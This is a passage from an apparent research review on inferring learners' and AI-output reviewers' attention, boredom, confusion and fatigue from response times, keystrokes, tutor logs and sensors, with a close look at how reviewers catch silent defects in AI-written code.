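The measure identifies answers given too quickly to reflect a real attempt. It does not measure mood or fatigue. It is easy to apply to review because a log that records review times contains everything needed except the threshold.

Which reviews count as genuine depends mostly on the threshold, though. The table below applies four thresholds to an invented session of ten reviews. The last threshold is a minimum of one second for every ten words, which is more than twice as fast as most adults read.

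| Output | Words | Review time | 3 s | 5 s | 10 s | 1 s per 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 42 s | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 12 | 4 s | yes | no | no | yes |
| 3 | 160 | 9 s | yes | yes | no | no |
| 4 | 140 | 31 s | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | 15 | 6 s | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 6 | 150 | 4 s | yes | no | no | no |
| 7 | 20 | 8 s | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 8 | 170 | 12 s | yes | yes | yes | no |
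| 9 | 130 | 2 s | no | no | no | no |
| 10 | 110 | 27 s | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Response-time effort** | | | **90%** | **70%** | **40%** | **60%** |

The same session scores from 40% to 90%, depending on the threshold. The 10-second threshold fails outputs 2, 5 and 7, which are short enough for anyone to read in the time taken. It also passes output 8, although the reviewer would have had to read about 850 words a minute to finish it. The length-based threshold is clearly better, but it would still wrongly fail a reviewer who only had to check one figure in a long document.

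Test designers can check a response-time threshold by measuring how accurate the answers below it are, but reviewers' employers usually can't. On a multiple-choice question with four options, blind guesses are right about 25% of the time. If answers below the threshold are right about as often, the threshold is probably catching guesses. But in a review queue where 90% of the outputs are correct, someone who accepts everything unread is right 90% of the time, and a careful reviewer's acceptances will also mostly be right. An employer would need a good number of outputs with known errors to distinguish careful reviewers from those who accept everything.

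Response-time effort also works in only one direction, since a reviewer may not have spent a long wait reading.

### What a keyboard adds

Typing produces much more data than clicking because each key has a press time and a release time. If a typist presses A at 0 milliseconds and releases it at 90, then presses B at 150 and releases it at 230, the key-hold times are 90 and 80 milliseconds. The key gap is 150 milliseconds from press to press, or 60 from the release of A to the press of B. The release-to-press gap is negative when a typist presses the next key before releasing the last, as fast typists often do. Researchers count a long key gap as a pause, but they use different cut-offs. They also count deletions, usually as the share of keystrokes that are backspaces.

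In *Towards Automated Detection and Regulation of Affective States During Academic Writing*, Bixler and D'Mello (2013) tried to detect boredom from typing data. Forty-four people each typed three essays, then immediately watched recordings of their face and screen and labelled how they had felt in each 15-second interval. The researchers calculated 12 features per interval, including the amount typed and the shortest gap between keystrokes.

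The best model distinguished boredom from engagement with 87.0% accuracy and a kappa of 0.374. The high accuracy is weak evidence of skill, because always guessing the more common state would have been nearly as accurate. The formula for kappa implies a chance agreement of about 79%, so that state must have filled at least 79% of the intervals. When the model also had to recognise a neutral state, kappa fell to 0.171.

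Besides typing, these models used participants' college admission test scores and their interest in the writing task, neither of which appears in an interaction log. The labels were participants' guesses about their own past feelings, made partly by looking at their own faces.

### Fatigue at the keyboard

The evidence on fatigue is somewhat firmer. de Jong, Jolij and colleagues (2018), in *Age Modulates the Effects of Mental Fatigue on Typewriting*, had 24 younger and 24 middle-aged people do typing and mouse tasks for two hours while recording their brain activity. Both groups typed more slowly as time went on and reported more fatigue by the end. The decline in typing correlated with changes in a brain response that weakens as people tire, which is some independent evidence that the decline reflected fatigue.

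For *Dynamics in typewriting performance reflect mental fatigue during real-life office work* (de Jong, Bonvanie and colleagues, 2020), the team then logged keystrokes on the office computers of 45 university employees for six weeks. To protect privacy, the software recorded only when each keystroke happened and whether it was a backspace.

Over two hours of continuous typing, the average gap between keystrokes grew by about 12 milliseconds in the afternoon but did not change significantly in the morning. The share of backspaces rose by about 1.6 percentage points at both times of day. De Jong and colleagues interpret this as a change of strategy, in which people kept up their speed in the morning but made more errors that they had to correct, and by the afternoon had slowed down as well.

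This evidence describes an average office worker, and the analysis did not test whether the software could identify a tired person on a given afternoon. It also used hours of typing as a stand-in for fatigue. The statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of the results. They used more than 90,000 one-minute records, but each record was an average over the preceding 15 minutes, so neighbouring records were nearly identical. Participants also received feedback on their typing throughout each working day, which may have changed how they typed.

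The researchers could use data from only 22 of the 45 employees, because they needed more than 30 stretches of at least 45 minutes' continuous typing from each person. Many of the others did not type enough at the monitored computer, and people who mainly review AI outputs would probably not meet the requirement either. The software also left any gap longer than five seconds out of the average, although a reviewer is most likely to be reading during those gaps.

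A newer and much larger study, *Patterns of smartphone typing performance by time awake* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), supports the general pattern on phones. The researchers followed 366 American doctors in their first year of training, using watches and fitness trackers to estimate when they woke. Across 45,042 typing sessions, the doctors typed fastest about 7.5 hours after waking, at 0.098 standard deviations above their own average. By 15.3 hours, they were more than 0.1 standard deviations below it. Laboratory tests of alertness show a decline after a similar time awake.

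With so many sessions, Fang and colleagues could detect a very small effect, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. If you picked one session from a doctor's best hours and another from 15 hours after waking, the later one would be slower about 56% of the time, assuming speeds follow a bell curve, compared with 50% if there were no effect. A hospital could perhaps use such data to compare shift patterns across hundreds of staff, but it could not use one evening's typing to decide that a particular doctor was too tired to work.

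Comparing people with their own past typing removes differences between fast and slow typists, but not differences between tasks. In *Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features*, Babalola, Buddarapu and colleagues examined 8,576 writing sessions by American middle school students over a school year. For most features, much more of the variation came from the same student writing differently on different occasions than from lasting differences between students. Only a few features, all basic timing measures related to producing individual words, were even moderately stable. A change in somebody's pauses or deletions may therefore mean only that they have started a different kind of task.

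### Detecting copied typing

Keystrokes can support a much more accurate detector when the target is a way of typing. Some people who take the Duolingo English Test, a remote language exam, cheat by typing out an answer that a helper or a language model has written. In *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security*, Niu, Shih and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognise this from typing rhythm. The model receives the timing of each keystroke and whether it added text, deleted text or moved the cursor, but not which letter was typed.

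The researchers used 12,000 samples of writing from sessions where human supervisors had confirmed outside help, and 126,000 from sessions with no sign of cheating. On samples held back for testing, the model had an AUC of 0.952. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest samples, it detected 41.4% of the copied ones. A simpler model given only summary statistics, such as average key-hold time and the number of pauses, detected 12.6% at the same false alarm rate. So the order of pauses, bursts and corrections is very informative, and averages lose most of that information.

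There are good reasons why this works better than detecting boredom. Someone who is copying doesn't need to stop and work out what to write next, so the task itself changes the rhythm. A bored writer and an interested one are still both composing. The ground truth is better too, because supervisors had video evidence of cheating, whereas boredom and mind wandering usually have to come from self-report. (The labels are not perfect. They include only the copying that supervisors managed to confirm, and cleverer cheats may type differently.)

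Even this detector is not accurate enough to use alone. If 2% of test takers copied, more than half of the people it flagged would be honest. The model cleared 97.2% of honest samples from Eastern Asia and 99.8% from Northern America, so honest writers in Eastern Asia were falsely flagged about 12 times as often. Niu and colleagues nevertheless describe the differences between regions as small. They want human supervisors to confirm every case before anyone is penalized.

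For reviewers, a detector of this kind could at most show that someone had copied out a justification they were supposed to write themselves. It could not show whether they had read the AI output carefully or even opened it.

### When the whole response is one click

Most of these methods need a steady stream of responses, but approving an AI output may take a single click. The log of the Claude Code approval described earlier contained no key-hold times, gaps between keystrokes or deletions.

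Combining response times from several approvals is of limited help in detecting lapses in attention. deBettencourt and colleagues' participants responded every 0.8 seconds, so three responses spanned about 2.4 seconds. A reviewer who spends a minute on each output takes three minutes to give three responses, and a lapse could begin and end within that time. The circles and squares in the experiment were also equally easy to look at every time. AI outputs differ in length and difficulty, and those differences could easily hide the effect of a change in attention.

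An organisation could collect some keystrokes by requiring reviewers to type a reason for each decision. But a short reason such as "Looks fine, approved" has 20 characters, well below the 100-character minimum that Niu and colleagues set for the answers they analysed. Reviewers who edit an output type more, so their pauses may be worth studying in work such as checking AI-written code.

Another option is to add a second task purely to measure response times. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* used this method to measure the extra workload of using an AI assistant. Each of 20 students wore a small vibrating motor while reading code and pressed a button on their finger whenever it buzzed, every three to five seconds. Responses were 11.2% slower with the assistant, but the students did not rate the work as any more demanding, so the method detected a difference that self-report missed.

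But mental workload is a poor measure of disengagement. A reviewer concentrating hard on an output should respond to the buzz more slowly than one who has stopped reading it, so the slow responses might come from the better reviewer. The method also requires special equipment and interrupts people every few seconds, which few employers could justify for routine work. With an ordinary log of approvals, an analyst has to rely mainly on what the reviewer did before approving, such as opening a file, running a test or asking a question.

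## How are boredom, confusion and disengagement detected in learners?

Tutoring software records many of the intermediate actions that an approval log lacks. A student solving one equation might enter ten steps, get three wrong and ask for two hints, and the program stores the time and outcome of each. For about two decades, researchers have used these logs to infer when students are bored, confused or no longer trying. They call this "sensor-free" detection because it needs no camera or wearable device. It is probably the most thoroughly studied case of inferring mental states from logs, but the detectors are still fairly weak.

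### A detector for an algebra tutor

Baker, Gowda and colleagues (2012) describe a typical detector in *Towards Sensor-Free Affect Detection in Cognitive Tutor Algebra*. Cognitive Tutor Algebra sets multi-step problems, checks each step and offers hints. The researchers wanted to tell from its logs alone when each of 89 students was bored, confused, frustrated or concentrating.

Observers first collected ground truth in the classroom, making 763 observations with a method that the field later standardised as the Baker Rodrigo Ocumpaugh Monitoring Protocol (BROMP). In this method, as described in *Sensor-Free or Sensor-Full* (Paquette, Mott and colleagues, 2015), an observer takes students one at a time, in an order fixed before the session, and uses side glances to avoid disturbing them. The observer has up to 20 seconds to choose a label and records only the first state they see. If the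 student has left the room or fits none of the labels, the observer enters a question mark and the researchers discard the observation. To qualify, new observers must reach a kappa of at least 0.6 with a certified observer.

Baker and colleagues then matched each observation to a "clip", meaning the student's logged actions over the same 20 seconds. They described each action with 58 features, such as response time, errors and hint requests. A clip can contain several actions, so they summarised each feature by its minimum, maximum, average and total, which makes 4 × 58 = 232 numbers per clip. For example, if a student took three actions lasting 3, 5 and 10 seconds, the four numbers for response time would be 3, 10, 6 and 18.

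Next, they trained a separate classifier for each state, so that one model separated bored clips from all the others, for example. They tested each classifier on students whose data they had not used to train it. Otherwise, a model can learn the habits of particular students and appear to detect boredom when it is only identifying students who are often bored.

| State | Kappa | AUC |
|---|---|---|
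| Confusion | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Engaged concentration | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Boredom | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Frustration | 0.23 | 0.64 |

All four results are better than chance, but boredom made up only 5.9% of the observations, or about 45 clips. If the boredom detector raised flags as often as the observers recorded boredom, a kappa of 0.28 would mean that it found about a third of the clips that showed boredom, and that about two thirds of its flags were wrong.

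The result for confusion looks better but is much less certain, because confusion made up only 1.8% of the observations, or about 14 clips. A detector that flagged 14 clips would have a kappa of 0.27 if 4 were right, 0.42 if 6 were right, and 0.56 if 8 were right. Getting a couple more clips wrong could therefore move confusion from the top of the table to near the bottom.

### Progress since 2012

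Much of the earlier work used AutoTutor, a program that teaches through typed conversation. One attempt to detect learners' feelings from its dialogue logs picked the correct state out of five 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This 20% baseline implies that the five states were equally common in the test, which makes the task easier than it would be in a classroom where most students are concentrating most of the time.

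Later results are easier to compare with the algebra tutor's because several teams used live observers and tested their detectors on new students. *Sensor-Free Affect Detection for a Simulation-Based Science Inquiry Learning Environment* (Paquette, Baker and colleagues, 2014) studied a program in which students run simulated experiments. *Improving Sensor-Free Affect Detection Using Deep Learning* (Botelho, Baker and Heffernan, 2017) used ASSISTments, a widely used mathematics tutor. *Says Who?* (Zambrano, Nasiar and colleagues, 2024) used Crystal Island, a game in which students investigate a disease outbreak. The table shows each team's average result across the states it tried to detect.

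| Detector | Average kappa | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra tutor, 2012 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Science simulation, 2014 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| ASSISTments, best earlier method | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| ASSISTments, deep learning, 2017 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Crystal Island, observer labels, 2024 | 0.16 | 0.72 |

These results don't improve steadily, and the best kappa is probably too high. In the science simulation, Paquette and colleagues chose features partly by how well the models did on the held-out students, and kept the best of three types of model for each detector. Some detectors also had very few examples to learn from. For instance, the one for confusion while analysing data had only 10 observations of confusion.

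Botelho and colleagues applied deep learning to the same 7,663 observations and features as an earlier team, and AUC rose a lot while kappa fell slightly. Their network read each student's clips in order, so what the student had done a few minutes before could affect the current estimate. It was much better at ranking clips by how likely they were to show boredom or confusion, which is what AUC measures. Kappa, however, depends on the cutoff between "confused" and "not confused", which the researchers set at a score of 0.5. Before they rescaled the scores, the network seldom gave uncommon states a score that high. For confusion, it ended up with an AUC of 0.72 and a kappa of only 0.09.

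A detector can rank moments fairly well by how likely a learner is to be confused and still have no threshold at which most of its alarms are right. An employer who wanted to interrupt confused reviewers would face the same problem.

These figures also cover only part of what students did. The researchers used 1,214 of the 4,155 observations from the science simulation. They discarded the rest because the observer had entered a question mark, the student had been inactive for more than five minutes, or the student was doing something other than the experiments. A detector in daily use would encounter all of these situations.

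### Weak detectors and long records

A detector can provide useful information about a student's year even if it is unreliable at any single moment. *Emotional Learning Analytics*, a handbook chapter by D'Mello and Jensen, reports that researchers ran detectors for ASSISTments on old logs from 1,393 students. The estimated feelings and behaviours correlated with the students' scores on a standardised test, with strengths from 0.09 to 0.45. Estimates from the logs of 3,707 students also helped predict who would enrol in college several years later.

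For example, suppose a detector flags 60% of bored clips and 30% of all other clips. It will flag 31.5% of clips from a student who is bored 5% of the time, and 37.5% from a student who is bored 25% of the time. Over 20 clips, chance typically shifts each student's rate by about 10 percentage points, which is more than the 6-point difference between them. Over 1,000 clips, chance shifts it by only about 1.5 points, so the difference becomes fairly clear.

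This works only if the detector's errors don't depend on the student. If it labels slow reading as boredom, more data will strengthen the mistaken conclusion that slow readers are bored. A correlation between detected boredom and test scores doesn't rule this out, because slow readers may also get lower scores.

In the largest study that D'Mello and Jensen describe, Hutt and colleagues used self-reports instead of observers. They collected 133,966 reports from 69,174 students on Algebra Nation, an online mathematics platform. They predicted 18 states from 22 general features, such as pausing a video or taking a quiz, in the five minutes before each report. The correlations between predicted and reported states averaged 0.25, ranging from 0.08 for surprise to 0.34 for happiness. The models also worked on geometry students from the same platform, although detectors often do worse in other schools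 and programs. With so much data, the accuracy was probably modest because clicks of this kind don't contain much information about how a student feels, not because there were too few examples.

### Why behaviour is easier to detect than feeling

Some students finish problems without working them out, by typing one number after another until the tutor accepts one or by asking for hints until one gives the answer. Researchers call this gaming the system. The standard definition, which D'Mello and Jensen quote, is trying to succeed "by exploiting properties of the system rather than by learning the material". Gaming the system is probably the closest thing in education to reviewer disengagement, because the student completes the required steps without doing the thinking they are supposed to involve.

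In ASSISTments, detectors identified students' behaviour more accurately than their feelings. The AUC was between 0.802 and 0.819 for gaming the system and being off task, and between 0.632 and 0.678 for boredom, confusion, frustration and engaged concentration. The comparison is fair because the same observers labelled both behaviour and feelings in the same 229 students.

Gaming is easier to detect than boredom mainly because it consists of actions that the software records. Four wrong answers in six seconds are almost gaming by definition, but no particular action amounts to boredom. A bored student might guess, slow down or finish the exercise properly. The labels for gaming are probably better too, since an observer can see a student clicking through hints but has to infer boredom from the student's face and posture.

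Because gaming is a pattern of actions, people can also write it down as rules. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors*, a 2025 paper, describes how an expert looked at sequences of five student actions from Cognitive Tutor Algebra and explained aloud which ones looked like gaming and why. The expert's team turned the explanations into 13 patterns that a program could search for in a log. Researchers later combined the expert's knowledge with machine learning, and the 2025 paper builds on this work with a neural network whose workings people can inspect. At work, that would let employees see which actions had triggered a flag and dispute them.

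In this method, the expert and the detector both use the same log, so high agreement shows that a program can imitate the expert, not that the expert was right about the student. A student who already knows the material might click through the hints to reach the next topic, and the log would look much the same.

*Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) studies gaming the system by having students say what they are thinking while they use a tutor. It starts from the theory that gaming is an extreme form of self-regulated learning, in which students manage their own work but are typically not trying to learn. This could explain why messages discouraging gaming have reduced it, while adding game-like rewards has had limited success. If gaming is mostly a choice, treating it as tiredness will not help much, and the same could be true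 of a reviewer who has decided that checking is not worth the effort.

Researchers have also used logs to define other forms of disengagement. A student is "wheel-spinning" if they keep practising a skill without mastering it, and off-task behaviour appears as long inactivity. A wheel-spinning student may be trying very hard, so a detector based only on low activity would miss them.

Researchers have recently begun using language models in this work, mainly in a supporting role. *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors* (September 2026) uses a language model to simulate students who are engaged, gaming, wheel-spinning, off task or some mixture of these, so that AI tutors can be tested without real disengaged students. The researchers based their definitions of each state on established log indicators, such as rapid guessing, and had people check that the states were interpretable.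 They then tested whether the simulated sessions resembled real ones and whether the states remained distinguishable.

Simulated sessions could help show how a tutor responds to a student who guesses. But they are a poor way to validate a detector, because the researchers' definition of gaming makes the simulated student guess rapidly. A detector that looks for rapid guessing would succeed on these sessions even if rapid guessing were an unreliable sign of disengagement in real students.

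### Confusion can be a good sign

Bored learners generally learn less, but the evidence on confusion is mixed. In *Detection of Emotions during Learning with AutoTutor*, Graesser, McDaniel and colleagues (2006) describe confusion as a result of meeting an obstacle, a contradiction or something that does not fit. The learner then has to think to resolve it. They suggest that a tutor might sometimes leave a confused student alone for a while, because an earlier AutoTutor study found a large correlation between confusion and learning gains.

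How confusion relates to achievement seems to depend on how long it lasts. In *Exploring the Relationship between Novice Programmer Confusion and Achievement*, Lee, Rodrigo and colleagues studied beginners learning to program in Java. Two raters read samples of the students' compilation logs, which record each attempt to turn code into a working program, and marked those that seemed to show confusion. The researchers trained a model on these labels and applied it to the rest of the logs. Students with prolonged confusion did worse on their midterm exam, but students who became confused and then resolved it did significantly better than students who were never confused.

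The model agreed with the coders with a kappa of 0.86, far above the 0.40 for confusion in the algebra tutor, probably because the model and the coders had the same information. That information did not include the students' faces or their own reports of how they felt. A run of failed compilations shows that a student has not yet fixed the program, but that student could be confused, annoyed, bored or wrongly convinced that the next attempt will work. The detector may therefore have measured difficulty very accurately but confusion much less accurately.

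Rodrigo, who worked on that study, later used the measure in roughly this way with Andallaza and other colleagues (2013). They calculated it for low-achieving, average and high-achieving students, along with a score for how well the students fixed errors. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that all three had struggled with programming to similar extents.

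If the measure captures difficulty, the exam result is less surprising. It would then mean that students who ran into trouble and resolved it did better than students who never ran into trouble, some of whom may have attempted less. For reviewers, this suggests that analysts should focus more on whether a problem was resolved than on whether one occurred. A system that treated every sign of difficulty as a fault would penalise reviewers who had noticed that something was wrong.

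### Cameras, posture and brain activity

Cameras with a clear view can detect feelings more accurately than logs can. D'Mello and Jensen describe a study of 137 school students playing a physics game, in which detectors based on faces and movements had AUCs from 0.610 to 0.867 for different feelings and 0.816 for being off task. But the software could find a usable face in only 65% of cases, because students moved around, covered their faces or sat in poor light. Log-based detectors were less accurate but worked almost all the time. A combined system covered 98% of cases and lost less than 5% of the camera's accuracy.

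Posture sensors did much worse when Paquette, Mott and colleagues recorded 119 cadets at the United States Military Academy playing a game about treating battlefield casualties. The researchers built one set of detectors from the game's log and another from Microsoft Kinect data, which came from a camera that tracks the body. The log-based detectors did better overall, although their accuracy varied a lot between feelings. The posture-based ones were only slightly better than chance, even though they used many of the signs that earlier research had found useful.

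The equipment was also unreliable. The Kinect sometimes tracked an observer walking behind a cadet instead of the cadet, and a wristband that measured skin responses stopped recording early for many participants. The same equipment would probably have similar problems in an office.

Newer sensors have not solved this. *E3Sense* (Anupkrishnan, Sayar and colleagues, 2026) used a brain-activity headband, eye-tracking glasses and forehead electrodes to predict how engaged people were while watching educational videos. Participants rated their own engagement on a five-level scale, and a prediction counted as correct if it was within one level of their rating. The system scored 75.0% on people whose data was not used to train it, compared with 63.0% for always predicting the most common rating. That 12-point gain is based on only 15 people, and the system's score varied by about 7 points between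 test groups.

Speech can also be used when students work together. Venkatesha, Anindho and Blanchard (2026), in *Detecting Self-Reported Cognitive-Affective States in Collaborative Problem Solving*, compared tone of voice with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent the meaning of what someone says. They tried to detect seven states, including confusion and disengagement, in 27 people working in groups, and call their results preliminary baselines. Most reviewers of AI outputs work silently, so this approach would suit few of them. A language model could more easily analyse what reviewers type to a coding agent, but a reply of only "yes" contains very little evidence of the reviewer's state.

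### Whose label is right?

All of these detectors learn from human labels, and people disagree about what a student is feeling. To measure this disagreement, Graesser and colleagues had 28 college students use AutoTutor, then watch a video of their own face and screen and label what they had felt in each 20-second interval. A fellow student and two trained judges later labelled the same video.

| Who labelled the video | Kappa over all labels | Kappa at moments they chose to label |
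|---|---|---|
| Student and fellow student | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Student and first judge | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Student and second judge | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| First judge and second judge | 0.36 | 0.71 |

Fellow students were close to useless as judges, which is a bad sign for any plan to have co-workers judge each other's attention. The judges agreed well only at moments when they had chosen to stop the video because they saw something, mostly confusion, delight or frustration. At the fixed intervals, the most common label was neutral, and boredom was also fairly common. So outsiders can identify obvious reactions, but boredom often doesn't produce one.

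Live BROMP observers reach higher agreement than this. In the science simulation, pairs of observers had kappas from 0.60 to 0.72. They had more context than the video judges, including conversations with teachers and classmates. But two observers agreeing with each other does not mean the student would agree with them.

Zambrano and colleagues compared observers' labels with self-reports from 124 middle school students playing the game Crystal Island. Observers labelled the students using BROMP, and a character in the game texted the students to ask how they felt. Students said they were bored in 31.7% of their reports, while observers recorded boredom in 4.7% of their observations. Timing explains part of the gap, because the texts mostly arrived at milestones in the game, while the observers worked through the class in order. But earlier studies also found much more boredom in self-reports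 than in observations.

The researchers then trained one set of detectors on the self-reports and another on the observations, and ran both over the same 15,964 clips. The two sets' outputs barely correlated, which suggests that they had not learned to recognise the same feelings.

| State | Correlation between the two detectors |
|---|---|
| Happiness or delight | 0.24 |
| Focus or concentration | 0.20 |
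| Frustration | 0.16 |
| Boredom | 0.09 |
| Confusion | 0.01 |

Some of this is noise, since two inaccurate detectors of the same feeling would not correlate strongly either. But noise is a less convincing explanation for the mismatches between states. When the self-report detector indicated boredom, the observer detector was more likely to indicate confusion (0.17) than boredom. When the self-report detector indicated confusion, the observer detector tended to indicate concentration (0.20).

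Both labels could plausibly be correct. A student who is stuck and sees no way forward may look confused but feel bored. An interested student may be puzzled while looking absorbed in the game. Zambrano and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop treating disagreement between students and observers as proof that someone is wrong, and should consider building both kinds of detector. In *The Half-Life of Epistemic Emotions*, Zambrano, Ocumpaugh and colleagues (2025) later used both sets to study how students' feelings change over time.

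Their case rests partly on both kinds of boredom being related to something important. Students whom the self-report detector rated as more bored had less confidence in their own ability (correlation −0.29), and students whom the observer detector rated as more bored learned less (−0.39). However, the learning figure comes from only 46 students, and the self-report detector also correlated negatively with learning (−0.23), though not significantly. The data are too limited to show that the two kinds of boredom have different consequences.

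Learners also mean different things by "engagement". When Anupkrishnan and colleagues asked 18 of their participants what the word meant to them, some talked about attention and others about understanding or enjoyment. Giving a model these answers raised its score from 64.6% to 71.5%. The result is exploratory and comes from a small group, but it suggests that some of a detector's apparent error comes from people using the rating scale differently.

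An organisation that wanted to detect bored reviewers would have to choose between these labels, and different choices would produce different detectors. It can avoid much of this problem by asking instead whether a reviewer examined an output well enough to find its errors. That question is narrower, and the errors a reviewer caught or missed are direct evidence for answering it.

### What carries over to people reviewing AI outputs

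Tutoring software has the correct answer to every step, so it can log an error the moment a student makes one and estimate from past answers whether the student has learned a skill. Several detectors in the science simulation relied on such estimates. Software for reviewing AI outputs normally can't do either, because people review the outputs to find errors that the software can't identify. It also can't easily detect when confusion ends. A correct answer is good evidence that a student has worked something out, but a reviewer who accepts an output after a long pause may have understood it or given up.

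Tutors also record many small steps. Of the 127 features in the science simulation, 112 described the number and timing of a student's actions over the last minute or the last five actions. A reviewer who approves one output a minute produces only one action in the one-minute window and takes five minutes to fill the five-action window, so most of the features would be empty or nearly constant. Detectors with rich logs typically reached kappas of 0.2 to 0.4 for feelings, and a detector using an approval log would probably do worse.

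Detection is easier when reviewers edit and test what an AI system produces. When a programmer runs a test, sees it fail, changes a line and runs it again, the log resembles a student's, and the test result partly replaces the tutor's knowledge of the right answer. But how well it does so depends on the quality of the test. In the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the defective code passed all the checks that came with the task.

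The research on gaming is the most useful part for an employer because an analyst could define similar shortcuts for reviewers, such as accepting an output too quickly to have read it, or asking an agent whether its own work is correct and accepting the work if the answer is yes. These are patterns of action, so software could probably detect them about as well as it detects gaming. As with gaming, a reviewer might have a good reason for taking the shortcut.

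Employers could also use such a detector to evaluate the review task rather than individual reviewers. *Boredom Across Activities, and Across the Year* suggests something similar for schools, where boredom detectors can help to assess a curriculum as well as its students. If most reviewers start taking shortcuts on one type of output, the screen may be badly designed or the check may be pointless. Averaging over many people also makes the detector's errors less harmful, because no individual's job depends on a single flag. Employers would still need evidence that reviewers who take these shortcuts miss more errors than those who don't.

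## Which logged behaviours go with missed errors in AI outputs?

A few studies from 2026 offer some evidence. Researchers gave people AI outputs containing known errors, logged what each person did, and recorded which errors remained. The most detailed is the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which participants fixed the agent's silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks.

### Longer tasks and idle keyboards

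Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. They went without typing for 62.2% of the task when they caught it and 42.5% when they missed it. Multiplying these averages suggests that, roughly, most of the extra five minutes was time without typing, which was about 6.7 minutes when they caught the defect and 2.5 when they missed it. Typing time differed less, at about 4.1 and 3.3 minutes. Participants probably spent much of the time without typing reading the code and thinking about what could go wrong.

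The amount of activity was much less informative. The researchers examined 21 keyboard and cursor measures, and keystroke rate, deletions, cursor distance and cursor speed did not distinguish caught defects from missed ones. Software that treated steady typing as a sign of diligence could easily have marked down the people who were reviewing best.

The difference in time without typing is large, at 1.29 standard deviations. If both groups followed bell curves, that would give an AUC of about 0.82, better than most of the detectors of learners' feelings. But I expect a real detector to do worse, because this figure comes from the same 71 tasks in which the researchers found the difference.

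A participant who catches a defect also has to get the code corrected and test it again, and the reported durations cover the whole task. So some of the extra time results from catching the defect, and some of the time without typing may be spent waiting for the agent. An approval log that ends when the reviewer rejects an output would leave out the repair, so the gap in duration between careful and careless reviews could be much smaller.

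The tasks themselves complicate any rule based on time. About 12 people faced each silent defect:

| Task | What the defective code did | Fixed | Mean duration | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Merged classes that ran back to back | 8% | 8.7 min | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Dropped people who attended a second class | 25% | 7.3 min | 4.08 |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first reading, not its latest | 33% | 7.9 min | 4.00 |
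| Waitlist | Kept the first request listed, not the earliest made | 45% | 6.4 min | 4.27 |
| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 50% | 10.1 min | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 75% | 6.1 min | 4.50 |

Participants were fastest on Billing and also did best on it. They took over two minutes longer on Conflicts, where only one person in 12 fixed the defect. A rule that flags reviews shorter than seven minutes as careless would flag the average Billing participant but not the average Conflicts participant. Review time is therefore useful only for comparing people who reviewed the same output, or outputs known to be similarly difficult.

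### Running a check without examining the code

In 65 of the 71 tasks (91.5%), participants did more than the mandatory check. The Billing task shows why the extra checking so often didn't help.

The agent had to combine approved charges, refunds and cancellations into a total for each member. Its code treated a refund like a cancellation instead of subtracting it. Suppose three participants each run the code once. The first reruns the supplied example, which does not expose the problem. The second enters a $40 charge marked as cancelled and gets the correct total of $0. The third enters an approved $40 charge and a $40 refund, and gets $40 instead of $0. A log that counts runs would score all three equally, but only the third has produced evidence of the defect, and that person still has to notice that $40 is wrong.

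Participants checked a specific requirement in 40 of the 71 tasks. In five of those tasks, they checked for a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In the other 35, the checks produced evidence of the defect and led to 26 fixes. Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check.

A log of whether participants had done extra checking would also have shown no improvement between the first and second halves of the experiment, although they fixed far more defects in the second. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, then completed three more. They fixed 27.8% of silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, but the share of tasks with extra checking stayed almost the same (91.7% and 91.4%). The improvement came at a later step, recognising the defect, which participants did in 30.6% of first-round tasks and 54.3% of second-round tasks. Practice,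 as well as the feedback, may explain some of this improvement.

The researchers classified the checks by reading the participants' test code and 216 messages the participants had sent to the agent. When the purpose of an action was unclear, the researchers watched the video. An employer could try something similar, perhaps with a language model doing the reading, but only if its software stores the content of tests and messages and not just counts.

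Even this method does not show why someone failed. A person who only reruns the supplied example may have stopped trying, or may be a beginner who doesn't know which case to test. The five cases in which people produced the evidence and misread it look more like confusion or lack of skill than disengagement, but five is too few to say much about how such cases appear in a log.

### Confidence ratings and body sensors

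Asking reviewers to rate their confidence with each decision would not have helped an employer much here, although the ratings would be easy to log. In the first round, confidence averaged 4.30 out of 5 when participants caught the defect and 4.12 when they missed it. In the second round, it averaged 4.22 and 3.94. Seeing their first-round results barely changed participants' overall confidence on silent-defect tasks, which went from 4.17 to 4.09.

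Thoroughness ratings matched detection better when compared within the same person. The 16 participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on average, on the one they caught. In a workplace, though, reviewers would soon learn which rating their manager wanted, which would make the ratings less reliable.

The participants also wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze. Across all the silent-defect tasks, people who caught the defect rested their eyes on fewer points per minute than people who missed it (147 compared with 167). But the 16 people who caught one defect and missed one rested their eyes on about seven more points per minute during the task where they caught it. The overall pattern must therefore have come largely from differences between people, and a detector trained on the pooled data could have learned a rule that was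 backwards for the person it was monitoring.

Heart and breathing measures from a watch did not distinguish caught defects from missed ones. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) compared students programming with and without AI at two universities. Skin conductance correlated with performance when the students worked without AI, but not when they worked with it. Sensor results from ordinary programming may therefore not apply well to reviewing AI-written code.

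### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

Dissanayake and colleagues also examined whether obvious mistakes make people more careful. In some tasks, the agent's code failed the supplied checks and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, and in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

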